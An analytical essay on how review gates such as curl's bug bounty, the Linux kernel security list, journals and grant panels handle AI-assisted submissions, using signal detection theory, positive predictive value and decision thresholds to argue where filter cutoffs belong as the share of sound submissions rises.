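# How review institutions should adapt as AI submissions move from mostly noise to mostly signal

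## Review gates and the errors they make

A review gate is any body or process that decides which submissions get through. Open source maintainers run one when they choose which outside changes to accept, as do journals, grant agencies, and the bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Most gates receive more submissions than their experts can read carefully. For a long time, the work of preparing a submission kept out some of the worthless ones, because few people would spend a week writing something worthless. Generative AI removed much of that work. By 2025 maintainers were complaining of *slop*, submissions that look competent but are false or empty, and many gates tightened their filters. In 2026 some of the same gates began to receive AI-assisted submissions that were mostly sound, and filters that suited the earlier submissions can reject good work among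 the later ones.

### Four kinds of gate

In open source software, the usual submission is a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can send. Maintainers, who have permission to change the code, read the request and either merge it or close it. According to Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, maintainers consider whether a change is correct and whether it fits the project's conventions and design, and the contributor's reputation also affects the result. Merged code reaches users, and the maintainers have to look after it for as long as it stays in the project.

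A journal editor rejects some manuscripts at once and sends the rest to a few outside researchers, usually unpaid, whose reports guide the decision. Accepted papers enter the scientific record under the journal's name. Preprint servers post papers without peer review. Their moderators check that a paper belongs on the server and leave its correctness to readers. Even this lighter check is hard to sustain at arXiv, the largest preprint server, where Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were having trouble keeping up. arXiv now caps how many papers one person may submit, and *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) makes that decision central to a wider argument about protecting the scientific literature.

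At grant agencies, staff check that a proposal is eligible, panels of researchers score it, and a good score brings funding, often for several years. A proposal describes work that has not been done, so a panel cannot test it the way a maintainer can run a piece of code, and the agency seldom learns what the projects it turned down would have found.

curl, an open source tool and library for transferring data over the internet, is a clear example of a vulnerability gate. Its lead developer describes the steps in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A reporter files privately on HackerOne, a platform that hosts vulnerability reporting programmes, and one of seven experienced maintainers replies, on average within the first hour. The team closes most reports quickly and moves ordinary bugs to the public tracker. For the rest, it questions the reporter and tests code, which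 can take days. If the maintainers accept a report, they agree on a severity with the reporter, write a patch and a detailed public advisory, and reserve a CVE identifier, the number the security industry uses to catalogue a flaw. About a week before the release, they warn the makers of open source operating systems. In 2025 the reporter could then claim a cash bounty. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now rules out rewards, but a handful of trusted people still read the reports and explain each rejection.

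Most gates work in two stages, even where no one has explicitly separated them. A *quick filter* decides which submissions an expert reads, and the expert's *full review* decides which of those get through.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to read

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. They describe the older arrangement as an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return. A clear description and a set of tests used to be fair evidence that someone had understood the problem. AI now generates both, and the reviewer has to supply whatever understanding the contributor skipped. Even correct code can be slow to review if nobody explains why the project needs it or who will maintain it.

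Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that each vulnerability report to the curl project took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and some of his colleagues might have had only three hours a week for curl. Meanwhile, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that the hardest part of the reporter's work, the reproducer (code that triggers the flaw on demand), has become "just a prompt or two".

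Obvious junk takes little time to reject. Ellis (2026), who helped build the report queues at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* that the main burden comes from plausible reports that take a skilled person an hour to disprove. He cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, which was receiving around 10,000 reports a month, ten times the earlier volume. Disproving a false report took an engineer at least an hour. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but 24% of 10,000 reports still takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of about fifteen engineers. The time spent on invalid reports can therefore grow even as their share falls, if volume rises faster than the share declines.

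The burden also falls very unevenly. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. These came from 76 repositories, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The count is a minimum, because the search could not find bad requests that maintainers closed without marking.

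AI can review submissions as well as write them, so the gap may narrow, but it has not closed at curl. In his weekly email of December 5, 2026, Stenberg reported that AI review bots help the project check contributions, but people still review and approve every one by hand, and he now spends more time reviewing. For code review more widely, Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

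### Signal, noise and the cutoff

Two older fields, signal detection theory and screening research, deal with yes-or-no decisions on imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. It took shape in the 1950s in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied the ideas to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). Screening research, which comes from public health, asks whether to test for a disease at all, given how rare it is and what the follow-up costs. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces the field's principles to American work of around 1950, including a 1951 conference that produced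 ten criteria for a worthwhile screening programme. Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner gave those principles their best-known form in 1968.

A submission is *signal* if it deserves acceptance or action by the gate's own standard, and *noise* otherwise. The *base rate*, written *p* and called prevalence in medicine, is the share of incoming submissions that are signal. It depends heavily on the gate's standard. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's *confirmed rate*, the share of reports that the project accepts as real vulnerabilities, was 15 to 16% in the spring of 2026. Many of the other reports described genuine bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so if the gate accepted bugs of any kind, the base rate for the same reports would be much higher.

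Reviewers judge submissions by evidence of their quality, which can mislead. A rambling report may describe a real flaw, and a fluent one may describe an imaginary flaw. So reviewers need a *cutoff*, the level that the evidence must reach for a submission to pass. A good submission is a *hit* if it passes and a *miss* if it is rejected. A bad submission is a *false alarm* if it passes and a *correct rejection* if it doesn't.

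*Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer or filter can tell good submissions from bad, whatever the cutoff. Suppose the evidence for good submissions and the evidence for bad ones each follow a bell curve of the same width. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. It follows from the hit rate *H* (the share of good submissions that pass) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of bad submissions that pass):

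$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who passes 80% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. If the reviewer raises the cutoff until only half of the good submissions pass, the false alarm rate falls to about 5%, but d′ is still about 1.7 because the reviewer is no better at telling good submissions from bad ones.

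Acceptance rates depend on both the quality of submissions and the reviewers' cutoff. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, who found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would have been without the surge in AI contributions. Newcomers' work may have got worse, or maintainers may have raised their cutoff, and the merge rate alone is not enough to tell which.

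### One filter, three streams of submissions

What reviewers notice from day to day is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of the submissions let through that are in fact good. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, derives it for medical tests from Bayes' theorem. In the notation used here it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

The formula depends on the base rate *p* as well as the filter's own two rates, so the same filter can be nearly useless or nearly perfect depending on what is submitted. The table shows the results for 100 submissions at each of three base rates, using a filter with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate. The first two base rates roughly match the share of reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities in mid-2025 and in the spring of 2026; the third is hypothetical.

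| Of 100 submissions | 5 are good | 15 are good | 80 are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| False alarms | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 76 | 68 | 16 |
| Good share of what passes (PPV) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| Good share of what the filter rejects | 1 of 77 (1%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The filter passes the same fifth of the bad submissions in every column. When good submissions are rare, that fifth far outnumbers the four hits, and a reviewer who reads everything that passes wastes almost five readings for each useful one. As good submissions become more common, fewer bad ones get through, and hits outnumber false alarms once more than 20% of submissions are good.

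The change is fastest at the low end. Balayla gives the name prevalence threshold to the point where the curve of PPV against base rate bends most sharply, which in this notation is

$$p_e = \frac{\sqrt{HF} - F}{H - F}$$

For the filter in the table, this threshold is a base rate of one third. Below it, each additional percentage point of good submissions raises the PPV by more than a point (about three points at a base rate of 5%), and above it by less. When few submissions are good, a fairly small increase in their share can therefore greatly improve the quality of what the gate accepts.

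### Who pays for each error

A false alarm at the quick filter wastes a reviewer's time and often some goodwill. Stenberg wrote in 2025 about the emotional toll on his team as well as the hours lost. A false alarm at full review harms more people, because faulty code reaches users, a false result enters the literature or public money goes to a project that could never have worked. Thorner and Remein noted in a 1961 monograph on screening, which Schielen quotes, that false positives burden the people who do the follow-up and also discredit screening itself. Something similar happens when volunteers stop reading a queue because its submissions have wasted their time.

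A miss, where the gate turns away good work, harms the submitter and the public. The submitter's work is wasted, and they may not try again. Steinmacher and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, surveyed people whose pull requests had failed, and about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. Some of those requests were duplicates that maintainers rightly closed, so the figure reflects deserved rejections as well as mistaken ones. The public loses whatever the submission would have given it. For a vulnerability this can be serious, because the flaw stays open for the next person who finds it, and, as Ellis points out, that person may not report it. Stenberg refuses to ignore AI-assisted reports for the same reason, since ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users exposed.

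The harm from a miss also depends on whether there will be a second chance. Thorner and Remein held that a missed case does less harm if another screening will follow soon and the disease is slow and not infectious. A rejected manuscript can go to another journal within days, but an unfunded project may never happen.

Review gates have balanced misses against false alarms in opposite ways. Ellis and the other designers of Bugcrowd's queues believed they should never miss a real vulnerability, so a skilled person reviewed every plausible report. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, though the practice depended on plausible but wrong reports being rare. Google went to the other extreme in October 2026. It stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open source bounty programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI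 slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. A closed gate has no false alarms, but it misses every good report that the finder does not take elsewhere.

Reviewers are more likely to notice a bad submission that passed the filter than a good one it discarded. Someone who spends an hour on an imaginary bug knows by the end that it was imaginary, but a miss usually goes unnoticed because nobody reads what the filter discards. It comes to light only if somebody else finds the same thing or the gate runs an *audit*, a full review of randomly chosen submissions that the filter would have rejected or passed unread. In the last column of the table, half of the discarded submissions are good. The reviewers see only the submissions that passed, 94% of which are good, so they have every reason to think the filter is working well.

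## How the share of good AI submissions has changed

Few review institutions record what share of their submissions are good. Vulnerability programmes come closest, because someone has to check whether each reported flaw exists. curl has published unusually complete figures, which cover the years before AI-written reports were common, a fall in the share of good reports in 2025, and a recovery in 2026.

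### curl from 2019 to 2026

curl paid for vulnerability reports from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, traces the programme's decline to the second half of 2024, so the statistics he drew up after its first five and a half years make a reasonable baseline. The project had received 477 reports by then. It had confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19.4%) as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Another 311 (65.3%) were neither, and one was still open.

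In 2025 the confirmed rate dropped below 5%. By early July Stenberg had classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop. Adding that much slop to the earlier mix of reports would have lowered the confirmed rate only to about 12%, so the other reports must have got worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who wrote them, though less visibly. He also wondered whether earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws, and he thought some reporters cared more about making a finding sound critical than about improving curl. His figures cannot separate these causes.

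The rate of good reports to curl barely changed while bad reports multiplied. The project had confirmed 73 vulnerabilities by about October 2024 and 87 by January 2026. Those 14 additions in about fifteen months were close to the old pace of one a month. In one week of December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 20.

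By October 2025, AI tools were finding real bugs in curl. Two AI scanners, ZeroPath and Aisle, had listed 809 potential issues in the code. Stenberg (2025) reported in his weekly email of October 17 that about 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems. The maintainers went through the whole list, but an outsider who forwarded such findings unchecked would have been wrong about 85% of the time.

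By the summer of 2026, curl's problem was too many good reports. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, after about four months of heavy pressure. The confirmed rate had returned to 15 to 16% by April, and slop had all but disappeared. In May, more than one report a day was arriving, about double the pace of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Both the end of the bounty and better tools may have contributed to the improvement. In November 2026, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged that 41 of 45 findings from a scanning service run by Anthropic were real problems of some kind. The service differs from the two tools that produced the 2025 list, and Anthropic may have checked its findings more strictly before sending them. Still, a change from 15% to 91% is large enough that even a careless reporter with a current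 tool would often send something true.

The published record supports Stenberg's account. curl had published 188 vulnerabilities as of May 2026 and 215 as of the September release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 more for October, including the first since 2023 that the project rated HIGH. That makes 49 in about five months, compared with an earlier pace of about twelve a year. curl's own team decides what counts as a vulnerability, but it has to write a patch and a public advisory for each one, so it has little reason to overcount.

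| Period | Reports arriving | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 477, about 7 a month | 15.4% | 19.4% | – |
| 2025 | about 2 a week up to July | under 5% | – | about 20% up to July |
| 2026 | more than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April | about 43% up to early November | practically none since spring |

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the definition of signal

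curl's vulnerability gate was built to identify vulnerabilities, and about 15% of reports described one in 2026, about the same share as in 2019 to 2024. The share describing an ordinary bug rose from 19.4% to about 43%. Together, the two groups rose from 35% to a little under 60% of reports, though the 2026 total is approximate because the vulnerability figure dates from April and the bug figure covers most of the year. curl's reports are therefore mostly signal only if ordinary bugs count as signal.

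The same split appeared in an ordinary week at curl, which received seven reports in the period covered by Stenberg's weekly email of April 11, 2026. The team accepted one as a vulnerability, and most of the others described plain bugs or unclear documentation. Nearly all of them would have been useful to a project that wants to hear about every defect, but a team that reads private reports only to find security flaws had one useful report and six that belonged elsewhere.

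The definition of a good submission affects how useful a filter is, even when the reports stay the same. Suppose the earlier filter, which passes 80% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones, sorts equally well under either definition. If only vulnerabilities count, 41% of what it passes is good and 4% of what it rejects, as before. If ordinary bugs count too, the base rate rises from 15% to about 58%, and those figures rise to 85% and 26%. A team looking for vulnerabilities would lose little by leaving the rejected reports unread, but a team that wanted every bug would miss something useful in about one in four of them.

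AI tools, like human reporters, tend to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In May 2026 curl received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, which listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team agreed about one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were limitations already described in curl's documentation. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits reported 22 issues after a week on the code, presumably using OpenAI's models. As of Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, the project had accepted one as a vulnerability. Counting only vulnerabilities would put both exercises close to the worst months of 2025, but the Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives among them.

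A project's confirmed rate also depends on what it counts as a vulnerability. In autumn 2026, curl raised its threshold for LOW, its lowest severity rating, and it now more often treats issues it considers too unlikely to affect anyone as ordinary bugs. This would lower the confirmed rate even if reporters kept sending the same material, so any comparison of curl's rates for April 2026 and 2027 will have to allow for the change.

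### The Linux kernel's security list

The Linux kernel went through the same three periods, though its records are thinner. Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the dedicated list for reports of kernel security flaws, gave rough counts in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April. The list received two or three reports a week until about two years earlier. The number then rose to about ten a week, and the whole increase was AI slop. Since the start of 2026 it had been five to ten a day, and most of the reports were correct.

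These numbers imply that seven or eight of every ten reports in 2025 were slop. Even if only slightly more than half of the 2026 reports were correct, the list was getting at least 18 correct reports a week, compared with the two or three reports of any kind it once received.

Another maintainer's estimate makes the 2025 slump look much milder. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers and a member of the kernel's security team, as saying that about one hallucinated report was arriving each week. He may have meant only reports of flaws that did not exist, while Tarreau may have included vague or trivial ones, or the two may have had different months in mind. Because both men were estimating, the kernel's base rate for 2025 could have been from about a quarter to well over half.

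In March 2026, Kroah-Hartman told The Register that "the world switched" about a month earlier and that AI reports had become real. He did not know why. Better tools could explain the change, or a sudden interest among people who had not tried them before. PC Gamer covered the interview in *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*.

Kroah-Hartman had also run a small, informal trial. He gave an AI model one deliberately crude prompt and got back 60 problems, each with a proposed patch. About two thirds of the patches were right, and the rest were wrong but, in his judgement, still pointed to a fairly real problem. The share of good submissions in that batch was about 67% for someone who wanted patches ready to merge, and close to 100% for someone who wanted leads to follow up. Kroah-Hartman could recognise a wrong patch, which many people who send AI-written patches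 cannot do.

Kroah-Hartman's later estimates of the tools' accuracy are no better. In his 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he wrote that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. In August, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*, he estimated that a third or more of AI security findings are wrong or harmful. These figures describe model output before anyone checks it. The share of bad findings that reaches a project depends on how many submitters test them first, so two projects could receive very different shares from people using the same model.

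Most of the correct reports, moreover, did not need to go to the security list. In *Documentation*, a patch to the kernel's instructions for reporters, Tarreau (2026) wrote that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which should have been filed as regular bugs. As with curl, most reports were correct but fewer were security flaws. Even so, TechSpot (2026) reported in September that kernel developers were fixing nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities per release, up from roughly 500 for several years before. This count is good evidence of how many real flaws people are now finding, but it excludes reports that led nowhere, so it cannot be used to calculate a base rate.

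### Patches and pull requests

Code contributions can follow a quite different pattern from vulnerability reports, even at the same project. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, Stenberg (2026) noted that curl had seen no flood of AI pull requests or ordinary issues comparable to its flood of vulnerability reports. In January he had attributed the lack of a flood in pull requests to curl's automated testing. More than 200 jobs build and test every proposed change, and no maintainer needs to look at it until they pass. Poor pull requests may well arrive, but few reach a person. The share of good pull requests is therefore higher among those curl's reviewers see than among those submitted, and a project without such tests could receive the same requests and have many more poor ones reach its reviewers.

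The kernel's experience with patches is harder to interpret. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject AI-generated patches to the staging area, a part of the kernel that holds driver code in need of cleaning up. It's FOSS, in *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*, quoted him on the recent "onslaught" of them. His main reason, however, was that the staging area exists to let newcomers learn how to contribute, and an AI model that does the easy jobs defeats that purpose. Even a correct AI clean-up patch therefore counts as noise there. He makes an exception for security fixes if the submitter has tested them on the hardware in question and can explain how.

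Counts of bad pull requests are also not enough to calculate the share of good AI submissions, because that requires counting the good ones too. Raskin and colleagues counted the requests that maintainers had marked as slop, but not the AI-assisted ones that maintainers were glad to have. Merge rates include the good requests, but they also depend on how strict the maintainers are.

### Manuscripts and grant proposals

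The best evidence about journals comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*. Unlike research on published papers, it covers rejected manuscripts too. The task force ran the abstracts of all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 through Pangram, software that scores how much of a text looks AI-generated. The submissions from the nearly two years before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 served as a check on the software, which classed almost all of them as human-written. The task force also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Papers whose abstracts scored high generally contained a lot of AI text throughout, although individual papers varied a good deal.

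Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, compared with a 20% rise during the COVID-19 pandemic. The earlier window includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so growth since the release may be somewhat different. Manuscripts with little or no AI text became less common, and those with more of it accounted for all of the growth.

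Editorial decisions give a rough measure of quality by the journal's own standard. Manuscripts that pass both the editor's first look and outside review get an invitation to revise and resubmit. The outcomes since ChatGPT's release were as follows.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
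| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm. The second group did slightly better than the first, but the difference is within the range of chance. Prospects drop sharply above a score of 30%. The last column overstates the gap somewhat, because many of the most heavily AI-written papers are recent. Reviewers saw 144 of them. Editors then rejected 83 and invited 15 to revise, which leaves 46 presumably still awaiting a decision. Among reviewed papers with a decision, 15% in the top group were invited to revise, compared with 23% in the lowest. Most of the difference therefore arises at the editor's first look.

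The effect on the journal as a whole was modest. Manuscripts with a score above 30% made up a quarter of submissions after ChatGPT's release. Across all submissions, 10.3% received an invitation to revise, and without that quarter the figure would have been 12.2%. By contrast, curl's confirmed rate fell by about two thirds in 2025. But the journal's figures average over more than three years, and heavy AI use was most common towards the end, so the recent effect must be larger than the average.

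It is less clear that AI made the papers worse. After adjusting for readability, the authors' location, the editor and the date, Gartenberg and colleagues found that manuscripts with fully AI-written abstracts were desk-rejected about 19 percentage points more often than those with fully human-written ones. When they compared manuscripts by the same author, the association was no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that weaker or more hurried authors rely more on AI and would have done poorly anyway. But the same-author comparison uses fewer papers, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect.

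Publishing incentives probably affect who submits AI-heavy manuscripts. Gartenberg and colleagues compared business schools that changed their publishing habits after a prominent journal ranking appeared in 2005 with schools that had similar publication records before the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, AI-heavy submissions increased more at the first group. The researchers call their measure of incentives noisy, and their detector picks up AI writing but not AI help with analysis or coding. Their data also stop in February 2026, about when reports to curl and the kernel improved, so they would not show a similar improvement in manuscripts later that year.

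Gartenberg and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023. They also cite a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that on three large preprint servers, up to June 2024, authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not. We can't infer the share of good submissions from this growth, because it would look the same whether the extra papers were excellent or empty.

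Even outcome figures can mislead for grant proposals, because an agency with a fixed budget funds about the same number of projects however many people apply. If applications double, the success rate halves, even if the proposals are as good as the year before. Journals have a milder version of this problem, since busy editors may become choosier. Gartenberg and colleagues avoided it in their regressions by comparing manuscripts that arrived in the same quarter. An agency could do something similar by having panels score proposals from different years against one fixed standard, regardless of how many it can fund.

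### Opposite experiences in one month

Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open source programme on October 1, 2026, well after the quality of AI submissions to curl and the kernel had improved. Markovic reported the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid. The programme began in 2022 and had paid for flaws in projects such as the programming language Go, the web framework Angular and the data format Protocol Buffers. Google will still handle reports that arrived before the cutoff, and a separate programme may accept some that affect its cloud products. It directs other researchers to its remaining reward programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

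Five days later Stenberg presented his slides at a meeting of Netnod, a Swedish internet infrastructure organisation. He reported that curl's slop rate was staying low and that high-quality reports were arriving in large volumes.

The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look, partly because Google and curl may count different reports as valid. Google's statement gives no percentage and describes the quality of only the automated submissions. Its programme also had a narrow standard, under which a design or implementation flaw had to substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data in software built with Google's code. The criteria varied with the importance of the project. A report of a real but harmless crash in Go could fail that test, while curl would have filed it as an ordinary bug. About 85% of curl's reports were not vulnerabilities, so Stenberg could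 truthfully have said that the vast majority were not.

The submissions probably differed too. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, and a famous company with a published price list is an obvious target for people who run automated tools on code in the hope of being paid. No public figures show how much of the gap comes from payment and how much from the definition. By the time of Joe Miller's talk, 24% of the reports in Microsoft's queue had nothing to fix, which suggests that a large company doesn't necessarily receive mostly worthless reports.

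Similar projects were already receiving reports of different quality in 2025. When curl was overwhelmed with AI slop, HackerOne compared its bounty programme with those of other open source projects, including the programming language Ruby and the web framework Rails. Stenberg reported that over four quarters, curl's volume rose sharply while the others' stayed roughly flat or dipped slightly, and that curl's reports contained more noise. He suspected that the money attracted people to curl, but the other projects also paid, and he said he did not know why curl had a worse problem. By April 2026, Ruby was on his list of 27 other projects whose developers had told him they were now receiving many good AI-assisted reports. He had asked on social media, where people who have noticed a change are more likely to answer, so the list doesn't show how common the change was.

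Reports sent to the same project by different routes could differ in quality. In the December week when curl's team confirmed none of the twelve reports on HackerOne, it also received a stream of good ones, some by email.

Projects that base their expectations on news about another project can therefore be too strict or too lenient. A Rails maintainer who tightened the rules in 2025 after reading about curl would have been guarding against a flood that had not reached Rails. A Google programme manager who relaxed Google's rules in spring 2026, encouraged by curl's recovery, would have let more submissions through in the months before Google's own reviewers were overwhelmed.

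## Where to set the cutoff, and when to read at all

A review institution can work out how strict its quick filter should be if it knows roughly what share of its own submissions are good, how well the filter separates good from bad, and how much worse it is to miss a good submission than to spend time on a bad one.

### The best cutoff for a quick filter

Put the evidence about each submission on a scale measured in standard deviations, with the bell curve for bad submissions centred on 0 and the curve for good ones centred on d′. Take a submission whose evidence is *x*. The ratio of the two curves' heights at *x*, known as the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often a good submission looks like this than a bad one does. For these two curves it equals $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. Multiplying it by *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that any submission is good, gives the odds that this one is good. It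 should pass if those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be greater than

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

and taking logarithms turns this into a cutoff on the evidence scale:

$$\text{cutoff} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) give the same result for perception experiments. They measure the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks, so their version lacks the first term. The National Academies similarly set the threshold for a medical test by minimising the total burden of misclassified patients.

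Suppose d′ is 1.5 and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the best cutoff at each of five base rates, with the results for 100 submissions.

| Good share of submissions | Best cutoff | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Passed, of 100 | Good share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 44% | 5% | 7 | 32% |
| 15% | 0.83 | 75% | 20% | 28 | 39% |
| 30% | 0.24 | 90% | 40% | 55 | 49% |
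| 60% | −0.59 | 98% | 72% | 88 | 67% |
| 80% | −1.25 | over 99% | 89% | 98 | 82% |

When only 5% of submissions are good, the best filter turns away more than half of the good ones. Lowering the cutoff from 1.64 to 0.83 would let through about 1.5 more good submissions for every 100 received, but also 14 more bad ones. That is not worth it if missing a good submission is only five times as bad as passing a bad one.

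When 60% of submissions are good, the best cutoff is below zero, so a submission can pass even if it looks slightly worse than the typical bad one. A bad submission is 7.5 times as likely as a good one to produce evidence at the cutoff. But good submissions are 1.5 times as common, so the odds that a submission at the cutoff is good are one to five. That is just enough to pass it if rejecting a good submission is five times as bad as passing a bad one.

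In every row, a submission exactly at the cutoff has a one in six chance of being good, because that is the break-even point for those costs. A reviewer could therefore use one rule throughout, passing anything with a better than one in six chance, and change only the evidence needed to reach that chance. The reviewer would need a current estimate of the base rate, since the same rambling email might have a 3% chance of being right in one year and a 30% chance in another.

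The filter also helps much less as submissions improve. When 60% of submissions are good, it removes 11 of the 40 bad ones and one of the 60 good ones in every 100, so reviewers have to read 88 instead of 7. If they don't have time for that, each paper they read displaces another, which makes a false alarm worse and raises the best cutoff. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, for example, 76 in 100 would pass.

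People adjust their cutoffs roughly as the formula recommends, but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues in which participants had to tell a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. The best cutoff was 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, in the direction that favours answering "high". Healthy participants moved theirs only 0.13 on average, and those with anxiety or low mood moved theirs 0.05 the wrong way.

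### When reading pays

The formula assumes that an expert reads whatever passes the filter. But a gate can also reject or accept a submission unread, and sometimes one of those is the best choice. Doctors likewise choose between doing nothing, ordering a test and treating without testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities that separate these three options. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between them, because outside that range the result would not justify a change of plan.

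For a review gate, let *B* be the gain from accepting a good submission, *L* the loss from accepting a bad one and *c* the cost of reading one. Let *h* be the share of good submissions that a full review accepts and *f* the share of bad ones that it accepts by mistake. If rejecting a submission unread is worth 0, the average values of the other two options are

$$\text{accept unread: } pB-(1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{read: } phB-(1-p)fL-c$$

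Setting the value of reading equal to each alternative in turn gives the range in which reading is the best choice:

$$\frac{fL+c}{fL+hB} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{(1-f)L-c}{(1-f)L+(1-h)B}$$

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives the same two expressions in medical terms.

If *B* = 10, *L* = 20 and *c* = 1, and a reviewer accepts 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones, reading is the best option when between 27% and 89% of submissions are good. At 5%, reading loses about 2.5 units per submission, so it is better to reject everything unread. At 60%, reading gains 3.6 units, while accepting everything unread loses 2. At 95%, accepting everything unread is better, with a gain of 8.5 compared with 7.5 for reading, because the reviewer's time and the good work rejected by mistake outweigh the harm from the few bad submissions that a review would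 catch.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, used data on 5,220 patients in rural Burkina Faso to work out when nurses should use a rapid test on people with a fever. Above a certain probability of malaria, a nurse should treat without testing. That limit is only about 3% for young children because untreated malaria is so dangerous to them. Malaria caused 3.2% of fevers in children under five in the dry season and 63% in the rainy season, so nurses should treat them without testing in both seasons.

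For patients aged five and over, the probability in the dry season was 1.7%, just below the lower limit, so a nurse should neither test nor treat. In the rainy season it was 25%, between limits of 3% and 61%, so testing made sense. But those limits left out the price of the test and the drugs, and when Bisoffi and colleagues included it, testing this age group in the rainy season was no longer worthwhile.

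### Combining the filter with the two limits

A quick filter gives each submission its own probability of being good, and the limits apply to that probability as well as to the queue's average. They also give the relative loss from each kind of error, which the cutoff formula needs. In the example, sending a bad submission to full review uses 1 unit of reading time and carries a 10% chance of losing 20, for an expected loss of 3 units. Rejecting a good one unread gives up a 90% chance of gaining 10 but saves the 1 unit of reading time, for an expected loss of 8 units. Rejecting a good submission at the quick filter is therefore about 2.7 times as bad as passing a bad one.

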